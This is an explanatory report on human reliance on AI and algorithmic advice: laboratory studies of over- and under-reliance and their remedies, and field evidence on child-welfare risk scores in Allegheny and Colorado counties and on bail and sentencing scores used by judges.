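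The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when the trust rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when the rating was above 8. The first reduced under-reliance, the second reduced over-reliance, and both improved accuracy. Giving reasons for the AI's answer every time worked less well and made the doctors' final diagnoses less accurate. A compulsory ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

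The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 30 people in each condition. Under-reliance fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low, and over-reliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high.

This method would be hard to use in a benefits office. Participants had to report their trust after every decision, because attempts to estimate it from their behaviour mostly failed. They also learned immediately whether the advice was right. A caseworker may wait months for an outcome, which may be only the proxy. Her trust would then depend on how well the tool predicts the proxy.

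### Relying on a chatbot

The four-way count suits a system that makes one recommendation, which a person accepts or rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people use chatbots over several turns, and may accept only part of an answer, or accept an argument but not its conclusion. A caseworker might ask a chatbot to summarise 40 pages of notes before she has formed any view. If the summary leaves out a child's bruises and she closes the case, she has relied on the chatbot without receiving a recommendation.

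Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted. Someone over-relies if they use the chatbot and fail, and under-relies if they fail without it when it would have helped. This brings the measure closer to the goal, but good advice can still turn out badly through bad luck. The user's aim may also differ from the moral goal. For example, a caseworker who wants to clear her backlog may achieve that with a careless summary.

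Chatbots can also stop people from noticing what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could say they didn't know the answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people working alone said they didn't know in 44% of responses and answered correctly in 27%. With wrong AI advice, these figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%. The experiment did not measure how often chatbots are wrong.

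Some researchers call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from handing over a narrow task, such as using a calculator for a sum one has chosen oneself. In two experiments with about 500 people, described in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, ChatGPT users did better at their tasks but overestimated how well they had done.

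### Which remedies helped

The best-supported remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis found benefits from second opinions and from *cognitive forcing*, which makes users stop and reason before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Participants thought a prompt that asked "what if" questions was more helpful, so user surveys may be a poor way to choose a remedy.

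The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Raees and Papangelis found that showing similar examples, or the features behind a recommendation, usually had no effect on whether people relied on the right advice. An explanation can also make wrong advice sound reasonable. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

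The review also found no effect from showing an AI's uncertainty, which seems to conflict with the puzzle experiment. The results probably differ because the matched labels in that experiment let people see almost exactly when the advice was right. Showing uncertainty can reduce discrimination loss only if it gives people that information.

### Limits of laboratory tasks

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Participants had little at stake, and the tasks usually had a known answer. The experimenters also decided how often the advice would be wrong, which affects how much over-reliance they could find. Suppose people follow 30% of wrong advice. They over-rely in 15 cases out of 100 if half the advice is wrong, but in only 1.5 if 5% is wrong, unless rare mistakes make them less watchful. So researchers can't use results from an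 experiment where half the advice is wrong to predict how often staff will over-rely on a more accurate system.

Most of these experiments also asked participants for their own judgement before showing them the advice. Caseworkers who see the score from the start don't make that first judgement, and being asked for one may change how people decide. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow.

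An agency could run a more useful experiment by testing its own staff on past cases that experts have reviewed against the goal. This would avoid relying on novices and a doubtful answer key, but it would not reproduce the pressures of real work. Staff would know that no family's future depended on their answers, and they would have no other cases waiting.

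## What happens when caseworkers and judges see scores

Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a caseworker gathers the facts and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Both can see the score, a number from 1 to 20. They can also read the family's records and hear what the caller has alleged, though the tool doesn't take the allegations into account.

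Until November 2018, that number was the higher of two scores, one for the chance of removal from home and one for the chance of another report. If a call concerned several children, staff saw the highest score of any child. Later versions predict only removal because a high chance of another report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*). The early studies of the tool therefore measure how staff responded to a number based partly on the chance of another report.

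A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory" label, although a supervisor could still decide not to investigate.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For roughly the first year and a half, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

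De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether staff notice bad scores, because no agency could ethically show caseworkers wrong scores on purpose. They recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what staff saw and did. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, since staff had no choice about those.

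| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff gave the tool some weight. The county investigated about 45% of these calls both before and after August 2016, but among calls whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff also often investigated when the displayed score was too low. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to get a visit when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. Staff were worse at discounting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

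The visits suggest that staff had good reasons. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. But investigators also use judgement when they open a case, and the family history that the tool had missed may have influenced them too.

This kind of error was unusually easy to catch because the missing history was still in the county's database and staff had years of practice reading it without a score. (De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.) The doctors who corrected so little of the health-cost score's bias faced a harder problem because that system was working as designed. In the Allegheny study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have displayed, so the results can't show whether staff would notice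 that removal from home was itself a poor guide to the danger a child was in.

### The racial gap in Allegheny's investigations

The best-known finding about the tool is that caseworkers reduced the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points to 9 (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). The 20-point gap is hypothetical, not an earlier measurement. It would have occurred if the county had investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

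In April 2022, shortly before the paper's publication, the county told the researchers that its analysts used different data and rules for excluding cases. The researchers reran all their analyses and published the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Share of children investigated | Original analysis | Extended analysis |
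|---|---|---|
| Score alone (imaginary policy) | Black 71.0%, White 51.0% | Black 67.9%, White 50.0% |
| *Gap* | *20 points* | *17.9 points* |
| Staff who could see the score | Black 61.8%, White 52.8% | Black 50.2%, White 43.1% |
| *Gap* | *9 points* | *7.1 points* |
| Staff before the tool existed | Black 52.5%, White 41.2% | Black 50.5%, White 42.7% |
| *Gap* | *11.3 points* | *7.8 points* |

The new data still support the central claim that staff with the score produced a much smaller gap than the score alone would have, but they weaken one part of the comparison. The hypothetical score-only policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, and investigating more people can by itself produce a larger gap. But a much narrower policy of investigating only the children who qualified for the mandatory label would still have left a gap of 11.7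 points.

The last two rows show a more modest change in the county. In the extended analysis, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points afterwards. On these figures, staff kept the score from widening the gap, and the tool did little to narrow it. There is some evidence that the tool did more. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that an earlier version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool reduced racial gaps in investigations, cases opened and removals. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool.

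The rerun reversed another result. In the original analysis, the score alone was more accurate than staff (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the extended analysis it was less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). A decision counted as accurate if an investigated child was later removed or soon reported again, or if an uninvestigated child was neither. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They say that judging staff by the tool's targets measures them on something they aren't trying to do.

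Interviews help to explain why staff disagreed with the scores. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and questioned nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most said the tool scored families too high if they had used many public services, and too low if they hadn't. "Those people go to private therapists," one caseworker said of families with private insurance. Another wanted to take no action on a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a visit would have achieved nothing. In another case the score was low, but the caseworker wanted to investigate because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed medicine for the second time.

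Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so staff who discounted that contact would have narrowed the racial gap even if they never thought about race. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews came about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown staff the racial figures before asking about them.

A smaller gap is also not the same as better decisions, because investigation rates don't show which children came to harm.

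### A trial that looked at hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tracked children's hospital visits to measure the effect of making scores available to caseworkers. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned each household to have its score available or hidden, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again.

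Teams of about five caseworkers met each morning to discuss new reports. After someone read the allegation aloud, one member looked up the score, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Staff didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

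Grimon and Mills measured the trial's success by hospital visits, an outcome the model had never been trained on. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, such as those for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented, and combined them into an index of harm. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor about an old, untreated problem.

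Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when staff could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The standard error of that estimate implies a 95% range from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 29%. All six kinds of visit fell, but no single fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them.

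Some checks support the result. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score available, staff tried to look it up but could not because of a temporary problem. Those children did no better than children in the control group, so assignment to the treatment group alone did not improve their outcomes. The index also fell when the researchers combined the visits in other ways.

Staff investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate children with high scores more often. An evaluator who checked only whether decisions matched the scores more closely would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

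Staff had instead changed which children they picked at any given score. A randomised trial can detect this. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 children, 60 of whom will come to harm unless someone visits. Staff visit 300 children in each group but see the score in only one. If staff without the score visit 20 of the 60, the other 40 come to harm. If staff with the score visit 30, only 30 come to harm. Random assignment makes the two groups equally at risk at the start, so less harm among the unvisited children means that staff chose better.

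In the trial, the harm index among uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though this result also narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the treatment group, compared with 6% in the control group.

When the score was available, staff more often wrote in their meeting notes about custody, siblings and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising a long family history, which left staff more attention for the current allegation. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in the notes. The notes can't rule out the simpler explanation that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to think about the family's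 past.

The findings on race are weaker than the headlines suggest. Among children with below-average scores in the control group, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children. That difference nearly disappeared when staff could see the score. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, though not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant result for these differences because of a software error.

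### A trial in which staff followed the score

The second trial took place in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals over 14 months (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). The trials were similar in size, but staff responded to the scores in nearly opposite ways.

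| | Grimon and Mills | Baron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams choosing which reports to investigate | Supervisors choosing which cases need closer scrutiny |
| What they saw | A score from 1 to 20, after hearing the allegation | A risk score alongside the usual case records |
| What they changed | Which children they investigated, with no shift towards high scores | More foster placements and services for children at highest predicted risk |
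| What counted as success | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Racial gaps | Apparently smaller, but uncertain | No evidence that they widened |

In Northampton, the score worked roughly as its designers would expect. Staff did more for the children it flagged and changed little for the rest. In Colorado, it seems to have worked as a prompt. A manager who measured reliance by how often staff followed the score would rate the Northampton supervisors well and the Colorado teams poorly, although both trials found better outcomes.

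Northampton's outcome is the less convincing of the two because it counts maltreatment only when someone notices and reports it. Allegheny stopped predicting reports because they were a poor guide to danger. Moving a child into foster care also changes which adults see the child and might report maltreatment, so reports could fall even if the child is no safer. The two kinds of record can also disagree. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits fell, but the number of later reports did not fall significantly. Reports from the police, which are more often confirmed, appeared to fall by 12.5%, while those from schools appeared to rise by 7.6%, though chance could explain either change.

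The actions also differ in severity, since a needless investigation is intrusive and can frighten a family, while a needless foster placement separates a child from its parents. Neither a fall in reports nor an unchanged racial gap is enough to show that the extra placements in Northampton went to children in serious danger, though they may well have. The gap could stay the same even if the county placed too many children of every race.

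Checking a score against removals can mislead researchers once staff have seen the score. If supervisors remove more children because the children have high scores, a model that predicts removal will look more accurate than it was. This problem affects outcomes recorded outside the agency much less.

### What caseworkers say when the score appears

Recorded meetings show most directly how staff use a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool of the same family. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. Staff spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

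Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in between. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score whom the county would be expected to remove, but staff never discussed it. That percentage would have been more informative than the score's position on the scale. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, though it sounds high, and a score of 20 meant 48%. An agency could apply a threshold to those percentages, but it would have to decide how high a chance of removal justifies a visit.

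Staff didn't question the score when it matched the team's view, but explained it away when it didn't. They said the tool gave too much weight to old problems, or couldn't account for a family already seeing a counsellor. Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool's data didn't include the contents of the new report. But people who examine a score only when they disagree with it will miss the cases where they and the score are both wrong.

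Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had planned to take no action on a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered whether the child's cuts might be more than scratches. In the other, a score of 20 led staff to contact colleagues who were already investigating the family and tell them about a new allegation of sexual abuse. Across all the reports, there was no significant relation between the score and the decision to investigate.

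That last finding resembles the flat pattern in Grimon and Mills's trial, which nevertheless found less harm. The timing of the score may partly explain this. Staff in Douglas County formed a view before looking up the score, while staff in the other county looked it up after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. Seeing the score earlier can change what staff discuss, rather than only confirming or contradicting a view they already hold. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The transcripts also come from the tool's first months, and staff knew that researchers were recording them.

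Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county in the western United States over a longer period. For technical reasons, staff there could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers report that access to the score made staff less likely to investigate low-risk children and more likely to send those they did investigate to an informal assessment. It had no such effect for higher-risk children. The effects faded over time, even though staff looked at the score more often.

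This evidence warrants more caution than the trial evidence. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, despite similar average risk scores, and the reports they handled differed in other ways. The January 2026 draft is also inconsistent. It describes its method as comparing mornings with afternoons before and after the tool was introduced, but later says that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. One table links use of the tool to fewer repeat reports within two years, and another links it to more. The fading effect is plausible and worth checking elsewhere, because a trial lasting about a year could miss it.

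The paper also counts fewer investigations of low-scoring children as a gain in accuracy. It is a gain only if a low chance of removal means a low chance of harm. A child with no history on file will usually get a low score, even if their abuse has only just come to light.

The design of the screen also affected decisions. In this county, the screen turned from orange to red when the estimated chance of removal crossed a cut-off. Children just above that cut-off were more likely to be investigated than children just below it, although their estimated chances were almost the same. The other colour changes had no such effect, and one seemed to have the opposite effect.

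### Judges who override a score

Research on courts is less encouraging. Reformers expected the use of risk scores in bail decisions to bring a sharp and lasting drop in the number of people in jail. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later studies found either no effect or a much smaller drop, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendations.

Differences in how judges respond to risk scores can widen racial gaps. In Kentucky, Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive the scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, this happened because judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Cheng and colleagues describe the same study as showing that judges' decisions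 with the score were more unequal than both their earlier decisions and the score's recommendations.

The first of these reasons can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. Suppose a score recommends release for 100 White and 100 Black defendants in two counties, and the judges differ only in how often they agree with the recommendation.

| | County 1 | County 2 | Both counties |
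|---|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the recommendation | 90% | 50% | |
| White defendants | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Black defendants | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| White defendants released | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Black defendants released | 18 | 40 | 58 |

The result is a 24-point gap, and an auditor who looked at either judge alone would find nothing wrong. Training judges to treat defendants equally would not close the gap. The state would have to bring the second judge's use of the score closer to the first's, or find out which judge was making better decisions.

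Staff in Allegheny made outcomes more equal when they departed from the score, while judges in Kentucky who did so made them less equal. So we can't say in general whether human discretion corrects a score's bias or adds to it. The effect depends on what the score recommends and for whom staff and judges override it. Grimon and Mills cite a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang both for the worry that people make questionable overrides and as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm.

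Judges may also accept some mistakes more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly too low and tended to discount one that was too high. Allegheny's caseworkers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In both places, people resisted errors in one direction more than the other, which a single override rate would not show.

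There is little randomised evidence from courts. Imai and colleagues ran a trial of a bail score, but it involved only one judge, so it can't measure the differences between judges that mattered in Kentucky. Eiermann and colleagues list the trial among the studies that found uneven, modest or statistically insignificant effects. In their work on sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac instead compared defendants on either side of a cut-off in the score. Grimon and Mills point out that this design identifies the effect only at the cut-off. A judge might follow the recommendation in borderline cases and ignore it for a young defendant with a very high score, and the comparison would not detect this.

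### Records for judging an override

These studies were possible only because of unusually good records. An agency that stores just the latest score and the final decision can't tell which overrides were wise and which were careless.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact score, label and colour that staff saw, with the model's version | In Allegheny, the recalculated score often differed from the one on the screen |
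| Whether staff looked at the score, and whether they had already reached a view | A score can influence only people who see it before they decide |
| The reason for the decision, including legal duties and help already in place | A child already in custody may not need a visit, even with a score of 20 |
| Decisions that followed the score as well as overrides | Otherwise nobody can compare the two |
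| What later happened to everyone, including people on whom nobody acted | Harm among uninvestigated children was the main test in Grimon and Mills's trial |

The agency also has to define an override. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny took no action on 34% of the calls that staff saw labelled as mandatory. Cheng and colleagues found 21%, over a slightly longer period and with different rules for which cases to count. A newspaper could use either figure to argue that staff defied the tool or that they deferred to it.

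Whether an override looks right depends most on the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a child scores 19 for risk of removal and a supervisor decides against investigating. The county will rarely remove a child it never visits, so the removal record will probably make the override look right even if the child is being hurt. A decision to investigate a child who scored 3 can also look right, because the investigation makes a removal possible. In bail, a new arrest can count against a judge who released someone the score rated as dangerous, but arrest records can't show that a judge was wrong to detain someone the score rated as safe.

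An agency should therefore choose in advance at least one outcome that the model was not trained on and that staff cannot cause by their own decisions. In child protection, hospital visits for injury nearly meet this standard, because doctors treat children whether or not the county has investigated them. Hospital visits miss much neglect, however, so experts still need to review some files. No such record exists for detained defendants, so a court would have to compare lenient judges with strict ones, as the New York bail research did.

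Even the best outcome data can't by themselves show whether overrides help, because staff usually override a score when a case is unusual, so those cases already differ from the rest. If children whom staff visited despite a low score later suffer more injuries than other low-scoring children, the visits may have failed, or staff may have correctly picked out the children in most danger. Hiding the score at random for some families, as the Colorado trial did, lets the agency fairly compare outcomes when staff see the score with outcomes when they don't. To compare individual supervisors, it would also have to assign cases to them at random.
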